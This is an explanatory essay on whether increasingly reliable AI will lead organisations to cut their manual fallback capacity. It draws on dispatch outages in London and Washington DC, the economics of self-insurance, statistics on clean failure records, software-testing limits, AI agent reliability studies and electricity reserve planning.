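# Will reliable AI lead societies to dismantle their fallback capacity?

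## What fallback capacity is and how reliable AI could erode it

Fallback capacity is the people, skills, procedures, equipment and stocks that let a service continue when its main system fails. It costs money every year but is used less often as the main system improves. Artificial intelligence (AI) now does part of the work in call centres, software maintenance, medicine and finance. If it fails less often as it improves, backup staff and equipment may come to look like waste. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge raised this worry about automation in 1983, when she wrote about operators who lose the practice they need once a machine does their routine work. Whether AI will lead societies to give up their fallback capacity is a separate question from whether they would be worse off without it.

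### A dispatch room without its AI

Suppose an AI system runs ambulance dispatch for a large city. It answers emergency calls, judges how urgent each one is, and picks and sends a crew. If the system stops one night, ambulances can keep going out only if there are enough people to answer the phones and they can tell a cardiac arrest from a minor injury without on-screen prompts. They also need working radios, a supply of printed forms, an agreed way to record calls and pass them on, and a way to know which crews are free.

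Emergency centres give AI a much smaller role than this today. New Orleans has had an AI tool for about two years, but it answers only when every human call-taker is busy and the caller is within about 200 metres of a crash already reported, according to TechSpot's *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers* (2026). CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls* (2026) reports that an AI call-taker in Lake County, Indiana, which is used for non-emergency calls during a staffing shortage, handled more than 35,000 calls within months. According to Carey (2026), in *Survey*, 42% of centres answering 911, the American emergency number, are using, piloting or evaluating AI. The AI-run dispatch room is therefore a thought experiment, but dispatch rooms have lost their ordinary computers often enough to show what working by hand involves.

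London Ambulance Service's computer-aided dispatch system failed at about half past midnight on 1 January 2017. The service's *Report on the New Year's Day 2017 Computer Aided Dispatch system outage* (2017) describes a fallback that was in fairly good order. Call handlers switched to a card index that used the same triage system as the software. They had trained on it regularly, and managers had brought in extra clinicians for the holiday. BBC News' *London ambulance service hit by new year fault* reports that the live map of crews also failed, so staff relied on radio and paramedics typed locations into their satnavs by hand.

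The paper system could not keep up with the calls. The service normally takes 700 to 800 calls between midnight and 6 a.m., but on New Year's Day it takes more than 2,500, and paper is much slower than software. Managers asked neighbouring ambulance services for help, but those were busy too, and other emergency services answered 494 of London's calls. BBC News' *IT fault led to new year London ambulance delays, report finds* reports waits of up to seven hours and one call that nobody answered for nearly 25 minutes. The paper system and the volume of calls may have delayed treatment for one patient, who died.

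Four months later the same service went back to paper for overnight maintenance, and when the upgrade went wrong it stayed on paper until 1.30 pm. It measured no delays and diverted no calls. London's fallback could therefore handle an ordinary night and the morning after it, but not the city's busiest night. It lacked surge capacity, the ability to handle far more work than usual for a short time.

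When Washington DC's dispatch computers went down on 2 August 2024, the city had a manual fallback, but it lacked procedures for tracking crews. Call-takers wrote each call on a four-part form, and runners carried it to the police, fire and ambulance teams. FOX 5 DC's *DC addresses problems with 911 call center response following outage* reports that dispatchers sent a medic unit to an infant who had stopped breathing, without knowing that the unit was already on another call. Almost twelve minutes passed before the ambulance crew with the child found out. The infant died. Officials attributed the long wait on the family's first call to short staffing and said that the outage had not affected the telephones. They also promised new procedures for tracking crews in manual mode.

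### What the terms mean

Reliability is how rarely a system fails to do its job, measured over a stated period and set of conditions. London's system, for example, became unusable under the New Year load because of a fault left by a software upgrade 18 months earlier. Managers could have learned little about how it would perform that night from a reliability figure measured in quiet weeks.

A system can also fail to do its job while it is still running. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026), a paper on AI in British financial firms, gives the example of a model that scores credit applications while the firm expands to a new group of customers. The scores arrive on time and every availability measure looks healthy, but the decisions get steadily worse. Silent failures like this make any fallback hard to use, because nobody knows when to switch to it.

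People and skills are separate parts of the five that make up fallback capacity, though they are easy to confuse. Staff who have only ever approved an AI's choices lack the skills to make those choices themselves. Stocks matter little in dispatch, where they are just printed forms, but they matter a great deal where the fallback uses fuel or medicines. The readiness cost is the yearly cost of keeping all five parts usable, whether or not anyone uses them.

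Dismantling here includes deliberate cuts, which are easy to see, but also less visible losses of capacity. Shelby imagines a firm with an AI assistant for customer queries and a staffed contact centre that could take over from it. The greater danger in that case is that the firm will be tempted to shrink the contact centre until it is too small to take over, rather than that the assistant will fail.

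Fallback capacity can also decay without anyone deciding to dismantle it. *The Institutional Window* (Bauer, 2026) models a profession whose members learn to work without the AI only from cases where it fails and they are working through the problem themselves instead of approving its answer. As failures become rarer, members must work through a larger share of cases to maintain their skill. That share is 75% for software development, where the model sets the AI's failure rate at 30%, and 92% for radiology, where the rate is 10%. These figures are model outputs and depend on its assumption about how people learn.

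Fallback capacity may also never exist in the first place. A service that uses AI from the start has no manual version to return to. Lake County's shortage suggests a less obvious way this could happen. If an AI call-taker covers for vacancies and the centre never fills them, the centre will lack the staff it needs for a fallback, even though it dismissed no one.

Skill decay is hard to see from outside, because good AI makes everybody's output look good. Bauer describes an engineer, a radiologist and a developer who each sign off excellent work that an AI produced. Their clients cannot tell whether these professionals would catch a mistake in it. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (2025) proposes looking for cases where output with the AI rises while performance without it weakens. An organisation can only see the weakening if it sometimes turns the AI off.

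### Oversight, redundancy and resilience

Human oversight means that someone can watch an AI system and intervene. It doesn't supply a fallback, although discussions of AI safety often treat it as if it did. A supervisor who stops a misbehaving dispatch AI has exercised oversight successfully but still needs another way to answer the waiting emergency calls.

Redundancy means keeping a second copy of the same system. The copy protects well against a broken machine but poorly against a mistake that both copies share. A duplicate of London's dispatch software with the same upgrade might well have slowed to a halt too.

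Resilience is the wider ability to absorb a failure and recover from it. In London, this included restarting the software, which took 90 minutes, and reconciling the paper records with it, which contributed to a further four-hour delay before the service returned to normal. Fallback capacity is the part of resilience that keeps the service going in the meantime. Shelby also separates resilience from trustworthiness. The owner of an accurate, fair, well-documented and properly overseen AI system may still have no rehearsed way to continue without it.

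An institution can easily document a fallback that it cannot use. *Dispatch Center CAD System Failure Procedures* (2019), from the Santa Barbara County Sheriff's Office, tells dispatchers to check whether the fault affects every workstation, switch at once to paper call cards if it does, and then notify a list of people. This procedure is useful only if the people on shift can dispatch from cards. Shelby's rule is that a fallback "documented but not resourced is not a control". On this view, human oversight counts only where the human path has staff who remain competent without the AI and who use that path often enough to keep it working. A blunt test is whether an institution could run for 72 hours without AI, starting this week and under strain.

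### The argument in five premises

The case for expecting trouble goes like this.

1. AI will fail so seldom that its users stop expecting it to fail.
2. Organisations size their backup to the failures they have seen.
3. So they will cut their fallback capacity, let it decay or never build it.
4. Some failures will still come, and they will hit many users at once.
5. Users will not be able to replace the lost capacity in time.

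The claim that organisations size backup to experience fits London fairly well. Its dispatch system had ten unplanned outages between December 2013 and November 2016, and eight had no reported impact. Anyone judging by that record would have concluded that the paper backup worked. After the New Year's Day outage, an NHS England review found that the plans were not robust enough for a failure at the busiest time of the year. The claim fits Washington less well, because dispatchers there still lacked a good way to track crews by hand despite six outages between May and August 2024. Organisations may keep roughly no more backup than their past failures have shown they need, and they can keep less.

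Premise 3 can hold even if no one is careless. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model an organisation whose staff check work alongside an automated checker. Its managers foresee that skills will fade, but they may still choose to maintain less skill when the checker improves, because each extra unit of human skill then prevents fewer errors while the checker is working. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that firms that thin out their staff may keep up their throughput while losing the capacity to recover. Most firms measure throughput, so their ordinary performance figures will not show this loss.

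The fourth premise is that failures will persist and that they will be shared. In a shared failure, one cause disables many systems or users at once. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish this from a cascade, in which one service fails and drags down the next. Washington's outage was a small shared failure, which happened when a contractor sent a change meant for a few test devices to all of them. Shelby is concerned about a shared failure across an industry, with many firms relying on a handful of external models. London's plan relied on help from its neighbours, who could offer only limited help because New Year's Eve is busy everywhere. If they had also depended on the system that failed, they might have had no help to give.

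*AI Debris* (2026) observes that organisations often expect human capability to return by itself when they remove an AI system, but may find themselves short of skilled staff and of confidence in human judgement. Gan and Gan calculate that if new training takes four periods to have any effect and an organisation loses 10% of its skill in each period, it must start with about 37% more skill than it needs. Retraining people after a failure cannot improve the decisions they make before the training takes effect.

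### More harm per failure, or more harm in total

Two conclusions might follow from these premises. One is that each failure will do more harm than it would have done with the old backup in place. The other is that total expected harm will rise. People often argue for the first as if it established the second. But expected harm per year is the number of failures per year multiplied by the average harm of each, so if failures become rare enough, each can do more harm without increasing expected harm.

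In a hypothetical example, an old system fails ten times a year, and a well-practised fallback limits the harm to one unit per failure, or ten units a year. Its AI replacement fails only once in five years, but the fallback has gone, so each failure does twenty units of harm, an average of four units a year. The public is better off even though each failure is twenty times worse. Because failures are now fifty times rarer, the harm from each would have to grow more than fiftyfold before total harm exceeded that of the old system.

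In Gan and Gan's illustration, an organisation with the best checker detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works, against 86.8% with the weakest. But with the best checker, staff do no routine practice, and when it first fails they detect only 21.5% of errors, against 75.0% with the weakest. If those rates held throughout an outage, the organisation would still catch more errors overall with the best checker unless it was unavailable more than about 19% of the time, which is a great deal of downtime. In the model, staff start rebuilding their skill as soon as the checker fails, which favours the best checker further. These numbers illustrate a mechanism and do not come from any real workplace. The weakest checker could easily become the better choice if errors during an outage were much more harmful than errors on a normal day.

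Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the total expected loss across different places is the same whether or not failures tend to happen together, provided the size of each loss stays the same. By this measure, ten cities losing dispatch on the same night is as bad as each losing it on a different night. In practice the single night is probably worse because the cities cannot help each other, which increases the harm per failure. A society might also reasonably care about the chance of one terrible night for its own sake, which expected harm does not measure.

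Some critics of the argument say that cutting fallback capacity is efficient. They can accept all five premises and still reply that money spent guarding against very rare failures would do more good elsewhere. This objection depends on how much backup is worth the cost of keeping it ready. Others expect institutions to keep their backup however high the reliability figures are, because regulators or insurers will insist on it or because people remember the last disaster. Still others think that a second AI system can take over from the first, so human fallback capacity could disappear without much loss, provided the two systems do not fail together.

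## When it is right to cut backup, and what must be known first

The theory behind the case for cutting backup dates from 1972, when the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished two ways to deal with a possible loss. *Should We Do More When We Know Less?* (Li and Peter, 2018) defines self-protection as lowering the probability of the loss and self-insurance as lowering its size. *Wealth Effects on Self-Insurance and Self-Protection against Monetary and Nonmonetary Losses* (Lee, 2005) gives the household examples of a burglar alarm, which makes a theft less likely, and a fire extinguisher, which makes a fire less damaging.

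Making an AI system fail less often is self-protection. Fallback capacity is self-insurance, because it reduces the harm from a failure without making failure less likely. Self-insurance is worth less when self-protection succeeds. An extinguisher that would save $10,000 in a fire is worth $100 a year in a house with a 1% annual chance of fire, but only $10 a year once rewiring has cut the chance to 0.1%. According to Lee, a risk-averse person should buy at least some self-insurance if the probability of the loss, multiplied by the reduction in loss that the first dollar buys, is more than a dollar.

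Backup usually comes as a package rather than a dollar at a time. For an organisation that wants the lowest average cost, the rule is then:

*Keep the backup if failure rate × harm avoided per failure is greater than the readiness cost.*

Under this rule, even a terrible failure can be too rare to justify a standing backup. That is uncomfortable, but keeping the backup can also lead to deaths. An ambulance service that pays staff to stand by in case its computers fail has less to spend on crews, who treat patients every day. In the earlier hypothetical, the public was better off without the fallback, even before counting the money saved.

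The rule leaves out attitudes to risk, which can favour backup for some services even as failures become rarer. Lee finds that if wealth makes people less averse to risk, as is usually assumed, richer people buy less self-insurance against losing money. But they buy more against losing their health if good health makes wealth more enjoyable. By that reasoning, a society growing richer has some reason to keep more backup for ambulance dispatch and less for invoicing.

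### Lift attendants

Automation has seldom eliminated a human job completely. According to Quartz's *Over the last 60 years automation has totally eliminated just one US occupation*, the economist James Bessen found that only one of the 270 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census, elevator operator, had since disappeared because of automation. Few people today would want elevator operators back as a safety measure.

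Automatic lifts took decades to match manual ones. Early push-button lifts stopped level with the floor only if they moved slowly, and they answered one call at a time. Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators* describes how micro-levelling, invented in the early 1920s, made accurate stops possible at high speed. Some busy buildings then installed "dual control", which let an attendant drive during the morning, noon and evening rushes and switch the lift to automatic when traffic was light. In a 1953 patent application, quoted in Elevator World's *1950s Innovations in Elevator Cab Design*, an inventor named Lerch wrote that automatic lifts were as fast as manual ones and "substantially safer", because levelling and door operation no longer depended on human judgement. Lerch was selling an accessory for such lifts, so his claim is weak evidence on its own.

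Reliability is only part of why removing lift attendants did so little harm. When something goes wrong and a lift stops by itself, an attendant stranded with the passengers can do little beyond keeping them calm. Rescue comes from a mechanic or a fire crew, and buildings kept access to both, along with their stairs. An attendant therefore prevented almost no harm per failure, and no plausible failure rate could have justified putting one in every car. Later safety devices replaced more of what a careful attendant might have done. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Why you don't have to think twice about boarding an elevator* lists door restrictors in 1980, which lock the doors when the car is more than 18 inches from a floor, and an emergency phone in 2007 that reaches someone with training.

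The attendants could also cause failures. When New York's lift attendants went on strike in 1945, 1.5 million office workers could not get to their jobs and the city lost $100 million in taxes, according to Gizmodo. But attendants may have had benefits beyond running the lifts. In a 1953 newspaper article reproduced by Pessimists Archive, union president Dwyer argued that they could have prevented assaults, robberies and even murders in apartment buildings whose lifts had none. Dwyer was defending the jobs of 4,000 members, but people kept for one purpose often do other useful work, which a calculation based only on lift failures would miss.

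The most important difference between ambulance dispatch and lifts is that people still have emergencies such as heart attacks while dispatch is down, whereas passengers in a stopped lift are usually safe where they are. A trained person with a card index can still send help when the dispatch system fails.

### A worked example

A hypothetical emergency service spends $6 million a year to keep its fallback ready. A failure of the main system does $20 million of harm without the fallback and $2 million with it, so the fallback prevents $18 million of harm per failure. The average yearly cost of keeping or cutting the fallback depends on how often the main system fails.

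| Failure rate | Keep the backup | Cut the backup | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One a year | $8m | $20m | Keep |
| One in three years | $6.7m | $6.7m | Equal |
| One in ten years | $6.2m | $2m | Cut |
| One in 100 years | $6.02m | $0.2m | Cut |

The break-even failure rate is the annual cost of readiness divided by the harm avoided per failure. Here that is $6 million divided by $18 million, or one failure every three years. A service whose system improves from one failure a year to one in ten years should cut its backup, which saves an average of $4.2 million a year.

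The table also shows why a sensible cut can come all at once. As failures become rarer, the value of the backup falls gradually, from $18 million a year to $6 million and then to $1.8 million. The readiness cost stays at $6 million because every shift needs someone who can dispatch by hand, however rarely the computers stop. The best budget is therefore $6 million until failures fall to the break-even rate, and zero after that.

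If the service could buy backup in small amounts, the best budget would instead shrink gradually as failures became rarer. Suppose the harm from each failure were $20 million divided by one plus the number of millions spent on backup. The best budget would then be about $3.5 million at one failure a year, $1.6 million at one in three years and $0.4 million at one in ten. Some real backup works this way. A hospital, for example, can stock a few more or fewer days of a medicine. A control room is closer to all or nothing. Its managers might see ten years of improving reliability figures with no good reason to change anything, and then have good reason to close the whole fallback in a single budget round.

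A wrong decision costs little when the true failure rate is close to break-even. For example, if the system fails once in four years, a service that keeps its backup wastes $1.5 million a year. Further from break-even, cutting a backup that is needed can cost far more than keeping one that is not. Keeping a useless backup wastes at most the $6 million a year spent on it. A service that cuts because it believes failures are rare loses a net $12 million a year if the true rate is one a year, and $30 million a year if it is two. It also cannot quickly undo the mistake, because new staff take time to train. A service that waits can still cut the next year.

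The $18 million is uncertain too, since nobody knows how well a fallback will work until it is needed. Li and Peter find that a risk-averse person will pay less for a given amount of self-insurance if its effect is uncertain, because the uncertainty adds risk. But the same person may choose to buy more of it as a precaution. Doubts about whether a fallback will work are therefore a reason to value it less, but they can also be a reason to strengthen it.

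### How long a clean record has to be

Managers never observe the failure rate itself. They see a record, and in the case that matters most here the record is clean.

Suppose that failures arrive independently, at a constant average rate of λ a year. The chance of seeing none in n years is then e^(−λn). Statisticians commonly reject any rate that would have produced such a clean record less than 5% of the time. Setting e^(−λn) equal to 0.05 gives λn ≈ 3, so after n years without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n. To rule out the break-even rate of one failure in three years, the emergency service needs nine clean years. Three clean years would be weak evidence, because a system that fails at the break-even rate has a 37% chance of getting through three years without a failure.

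This is the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits its formal treatment to Hanley and Lippman-Hand in 1983. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces discussion of it in medicine to 1975. Drug companies use it to estimate the highest likely risk of side effects that never appeared in their trials. If none of 3,000 patients had a particular reaction, the true risk could still be as high as one in 1,000.

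With few separate trials, the approximation is loose and the exact formula is better. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) applies the exact formula to a proposal to let an AI agent act unattended after humans have approved ten of its actions without finding a fault. If the agent fails with probability ε each time, the chance of ten clean actions is (1 − ε)^10, which falls to 5% when ε is 25.9%. Ten clean approvals therefore do not rule out, at 95% confidence, an agent that fails a quarter of the time.

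Because the break-even rate is the readiness cost divided by the harm avoided, the number of clean years needed is three times the harm avoided divided by the readiness cost. In the example, that is 3 × 18 / 6 = 9 years. If each failure did a hundred times as much avoidable harm and the backup cost the same, the wait would be 900 years. A clean record is therefore least able to justify a cut in the services where a failure would be worst.

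A manager could fairly object that 95% confidence is a scientist's standard and that a budget needs only a best guess. Someone who starts by treating every rate as equally likely should expect a rate of 1/n after n clean years. That estimate falls to the break-even rate after three years, so a manager minimising average cost would cut backup then instead of after nine. The best guess is the right standard if the service can restore its backup cheaply when the guess turns out to be wrong. Where rebuilding takes years, cutting too early is a worse mistake than cutting too late, which is a reason to wait longer than three years, though not necessarily the full nine.

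Organisations can shorten the wait by pooling their records, but only for failures that occur independently in each one. If nine similar cities each run the same dispatch AI for a year without trouble, their combined nine years are enough to rule out local failures, such as a broken server, as frequent as one every three years per city. But they have only one year of evidence about faults that would stop the AI in all nine cities at once, and that record is compatible with three such failures a year. Customers of the same AI supplier can share such a fault, so the pooled figure is most misleading about the failures in which the cities could not help each other.

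Updates also weaken old records. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, say that evidence about an AI system's reliability expires when its model, source documents or software tools change, and that engineers should retest whatever the change affects. If a supplier replaces the model every six months, no version builds up more than six months of experience. By itself, six months without a failure is compatible with an average of six failures a year. When little has changed, managers can reasonably carry some evidence over to the next version, but they are then relying partly on a judgement about the update.

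A clean record may also overstate how reliable a system is. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a review of methods for studying side effects, advises readers of a trial with no recorded harm to ask how thoroughly anybody looked for it. The same problem arises with AI whenever it can fail silently. In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, the agent built its record while people were reviewing its actions, but the operator needs to know how often it will fail once they stop. Standby staff who fix small faults before they spread help keep the failure rate low, so cutting them because the rate is low could raise it.

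Calculating a failure rate also requires a denominator, such as miles driven. Pan and colleagues studied 479 occasions between December 2017 and November 2019 when test cars from four companies dropped out of self-driving mode on Californian roads. The companies rank differently by number of events than by events per mile. Waymo's rate appeared to fall by about 2% a month, but its event counts varied about twice as much as they would if the events were independent. After allowing for this, Pan and colleagues could not distinguish the trend from no change. AI operators seldom publish the equivalent of mileage, such as the number of tasks an agent has attempted, so outsiders often cannot turn reports of AI failures into rates.

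### The limits of testing

Engineers could try to test a system heavily before anyone depends on it, instead of waiting years. Software reliability researchers examined this idea closely in the early 1990s and were pessimistic about it for the most dangerous uses.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini gave the general argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Someone who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and sees it run for some period without failing should give it only an even chance of running that long again without failing. After ten years without failure, the chance of ten more is 50%, and the chance of a hundred more is about 9%. Strong confidence that a program will run without failure for a long period therefore requires either testing it for longer than that period or having other evidence.

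In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also published in 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long such testing would take. Their example is a control system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which means it would fail about once every ten billion hours on average. Engineers testing one copy would expect to wait 1.14 million years for a failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

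They also did not think engineers could rely on a trend of improvement. In an experiment they reanalysed, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after one bug was removed to less than 0.1% after six were removed. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target once its 23rd bug was removed, but testers would need about 340,000 years to find that bug. Each fix leaves faults that are rarer and so harder to find. A manager who watches an AI system improve faces the same problem.

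Butler and Finelli also show how 100 years of testing could mislead. Suppose several versions of a program, written by separate teams, each fail about once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, two of them will fail at the same time about once in ten billion hours. But if they actually fail together once in ten million hours, testers could run them for 100 years and probably never see it happen. They would conclude that the versions were independent and overestimate the safety of the whole system by a factor of several hundred.

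These standards are far stricter than those in the worked example. One failure in three years is about one in 26,000 hours, which Butler and Finelli class as moderate reliability and which can be established by testing for long enough. They reserve "ultrareliability" for less than one failure in ten million hours, or roughly one in 1,140 years. For a backup costing $6 million a year, the break-even rate is that low only if each failure does about $6.8 billion of avoidable harm. A failure in one city's dispatch room would do far less harm than that, but a fault that stopped payments or emergency calls across a country might do that much. For failures of that size, no record or test can show that the backup is no longer worth its cost.

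### What measurements of AI agents show

Most tests of AI systems measure how often a model gets a task right, which is only loosely related to whether a service can do without its fallback. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to measure reliability separately in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and they used its 26 tasks with verified answers. Every agent attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made software tools fail on purpose.

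Outcome consistency, one of their twelve measures, captures how predictably an agent succeeds or fails at each task, which accuracy does not. If an agent succeeds at a task with frequency p, the task scores (2p − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds at half its tasks and always fails at the other half scores 1, while one that succeeds at every task half the time scores 0, though both are 50% accurate. An organisation using the first agent can keep people just for the tasks the agent fails at, but with the second it needs people who can do every task.

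Rabanser and colleagues found that over 24 months, accuracy rose a good deal but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Consistency stayed low across all the models, and many still made mistakes when a request was rephrased. Recent models did predict their own chances of success more accurately, and they broke the rules of the airline task much less often. Mistakes over charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

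These results suggest that the agents of mid-2026 still failed too often for their users to forget about failure. An organisation that used them for demanding work would have seen enough failures to know what its backup was for. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds at 90% of its tasks but fails unpredictably at the rest can be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, yet unacceptable when it works autonomously.

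The study is a limited guide to the break-even calculation. Its two benchmarks cover a narrow range of work, and each used a single software setup for running the agents. Five attempts are also weak evidence about any one task, since an agent that succeeds all five times could still have a failure rate of up to 45% by the exact version of the rule of three. More fundamentally, a benchmark counts failed tasks, whereas the need for a fallback often comes from an outage. An airline can correct a single wrong refund, but it needs a staffed contact centre if the agent stops answering overnight.

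Small failure rates per task also add up. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* gives the example of an agent whose failure rate could be as high as 0.5% per action. At that rate, 1,000 unattended actions, which a busy service might complete in a morning, would produce five expected failures and a 99.3% chance of at least one.

Kaur applies similar arithmetic to red-team evaluations, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour, and finds that they are more informative about common harms than rare ones. If testers want to know whether a model misbehaves 1% or 0.5% of the time, 458 prompts with no misbehaviour shift the odds tenfold towards the lower rate. One widely used set has 520 prompts. But if the possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, 520 clean prompts multiply the odds of the higher rate by only 0.77, so somebody who thought the two equally likely should hardly change their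 mind. Even 100,000 clean prompts cannot halve the odds of a given rate relative to one half as high if the given rate is below about 14 in a million.

### What proof, simulation and prior knowledge can add

All these waiting times assume that the clean record is the only evidence, but engineers usually have more. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014), of the British Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, replies to the pessimists that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. He also argues that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

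Mathematical proof can remove much of the need for testing. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) combines proof with sampling. In one example, a safety monitor can go wrong only when its input is 50 or more, which happens in about 0.6% of cases. A solver, a program that settles logical questions, proves in one step that the monitor behaves correctly on all other inputs. Testers can then concentrate on the remaining inputs, where each test is 176 times as informative as a test drawn at random. On programs whose failures are rare but concentrated like this, the combined method needed up to 100 times fewer runs than random testing.

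The tool requires a precise condition for failure and a known distribution of numerical inputs. The ordinary software around an AI model, including the code that decides when to hand calls over to people, may meet these requirements. It is much harder to specify the correct response to every frightened caller, or how often each kind of call will come. Proof can therefore rule out some causes of an outage without showing whether the model's judgements are good.

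Engineers can use simulation to test a system faster than real time, which can help a lot when the system makes decisions slowly. In Butler and Finelli's example, a control system that receives ten inputs a second has an expected test time of 1.14 million years. If it received one input a day and testers could still run each in a tenth of a second, the expected time would fall to 1.32 years. They doubted that real-time systems would often benefit, partly because someone must work out whether each answer is correct. But many AI services make decisions slowly enough, and a dispatch centre could replay a decade of old calls in days. The replay would not test the system on a kind of emergency that has never happened, or on a night busier than any on record.

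Testers can also try to provoke failures instead of waiting for them to occur. Kaur calculates that a single run of a procedure that exposes 90% of unsafe models and wrongly flags only 10% of safe ones gives as much evidence as about 4,400 routine prompts when the harm rate is one in 1,000. An emergency service might run a comparable test by putting New Year's Eve traffic through its system right after an upgrade. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test query is to trigger a bad response, then extrapolates from the highest of these probabilities to the far larger number of queries a deployed model will receive. The forecast depends on future queries resembling past ones and on the pattern among the highest probabilities continuing beyond the range tested.

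Engineers can count prior knowledge in clean years, alongside the operating record. If they can defend counting their proofs, simulations and experience with similar systems as six clean years, three actual clean years would bring the total to nine, and the emergency service could cut its backup at 95% confidence. This is a legitimate way to shorten the wait, and it often makes sense at moderate failure rates. At very low rates, almost all of the confidence has to come from the prior claim. If the service needed 900 clean years, three years of operation would provide almost no evidence about whether the engineers were right to claim the other 897.

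### When others bear the harm

The $20 million in the worked example is the harm from a failure at one service while its neighbours are working normally. If the neighbours have failed too, nobody can take the overflow. Suppose the harm then rises to $80 million, and the backup still removes 90% of it, leaving $8 million. At one failure in ten years, keeping the backup costs $6.8 million a year and cutting it costs $8 million, so the service should keep it. The break-even rate drops from one failure in three years to one in twelve, and the clean record needed to justify a cut grows from nine years to 36.

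This result depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that every failure is shared. If some remain local and do only $20 million of harm, then at one failure in ten years the backup is worth keeping only if at least 78% of failures are shared. The second is that the backup works as well on a very bad night as on an ordinary one. If it removes less than 75% of the $80 million, cutting is again cheaper. London's paper system managed an ordinary night but fell behind on New Year's Eve, which suggests that this could happen. A service that keeps backup because of shared failures has to pay for enough surge capacity to be useful during one.

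Even a well-informed operator may cut backup too soon, because it usually bears only part of the harm from a failure. Patients, their families and neighbouring services bear the rest. Suppose the operator's share of the $80 million is a quarter, through compensation, overtime and lost contracts. A failure then costs it $20 million without the backup and $2 million with it, as in the original example. It will cut the backup once failures are rarer than one every three years, although the public would be better off keeping it until they are rarer than one every twelve.

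If there is one failure every ten years, the operator saves $4.2 million a year by cutting backup. Everyone else loses a combined average of $5.4 million a year, so society is $1.2 million a year worse off. This can happen even if the operator's reliability figures are accurate and its saving is real. In most years, nobody will suffer any visible loss.

Commercial insurance can make matters worse by giving an operator less reason to maintain a fallback, unless the insurer requires one. Li and Peter report Ehrlich and Becker's finding that market insurance and self-insurance are substitutes, so people who have more of one want less of the other. A policy against outages reimburses the operator after a failure, but the payment does not get an ambulance to anyone who calls during the outage.

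Mutual aid also gives each service a reason to keep less spare capacity of its own, because it benefits from its neighbours' capacity without paying for it. A government can respond by making operators liable for more of the harm, which moves their break-even rate closer to the public's. But liability works poorly when a single very large failure would bankrupt an operator, because the operator cannot pay more than it owns. The government can instead set the amount of backup directly, as electricity planners do when they size reserves to meet a reliability standard.

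## Electricity reserves: backup sized by a reliability formula

A power grid needs spare generating capacity for the hours when plants break down or demand runs unusually high. Planners measure it by the reserve margin:

*Reserve margin = (capacity − expected peak demand) ÷ expected peak demand.*

A grid that can generate 115 gigawatts and expects peak demand of 100 has a reserve margin of 15%. Planners calculate the margin they need partly from how often plants fail, so electricity is a fairly direct test of whether better reliability leads to less backup.

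### How planners choose the margin

Most North American grids follow a standard called "one day in ten years." Planners estimate the average number of days a year on which supply will fall short, and call for enough capacity to keep that number at 0.1 or below. The standard doesn't measure how severe a shortage is, so a small one lasting an hour counts the same as one that blacks out a third of a state from morning to night.

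The alternative is to choose the reserve margin that minimizes the combined cost of plants and blackouts. At that margin, one more plant costs as much as the harm it prevents. Planners therefore need a value of lost load, the cost to customers of each megawatt-hour (MWh) they want but cannot get. *Estimation of the Market Equilibrium and Economically Optimal Reserve Margins* (Carden and Dombrowsky, 2021), a study for ERCOT, the operator of most of the Texas grid, used $9,000 per MWh and put the cost of a new gas plant at $93,500 a year for each megawatt (MW) of capacity. If preventing blackouts were the plant's only use, it would have to prevent about ten hours of them a year to cover its cost, which is the break-even rule applied to hours instead of failures. An extra plant also saves fuel and reduces the need for other emergency measures, so Carden and Dombrowsky expected only 2.6 hours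 of shortage a year at the cheapest margin.

Carden and Dombrowsky estimated how often shortages would occur at each reserve margin by simulating the Texas grid of 2024 hour by hour. Each run combined the weather of one of 40 past years, one of five errors in the demand forecast and one of 50 random sequences of plant breakdowns, for a total of 10,000 simulated years per margin. Plants failed and returned to service at random, at rates taken from operating records. An efficient gas plant, for example, typically ran for 1,312 hours before failing and took 32 hours to repair. A day counted as a shortage if available capacity fell below demand plus a cushion of 1,000 MW. They then added up the cost of plants, fuel and shortages at each margin to find the one with the lowest total.

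*Estimating the Economically Optimal Reserve Margin in ERCOT* (Newell, Spees and colleagues, 2014), an earlier study led by the consultancy Brattle Group, used the same program. Both studies found that the traditional standard requires more backup than the amount that would minimise average cost.

| Study | Cheapest margin | Margin the market would support | Margin for one day in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
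| Newell and colleagues (2014) | 10.2% | 11.5% | 14.1% |
| Carden and Dombrowsky (2021) | 11% | 12.25% | 15.75% |

The middle column matters because Texas was the only North American grid at the time without a required reserve margin. Investors decided how much capacity to build, and they built more when shortages raised prices.

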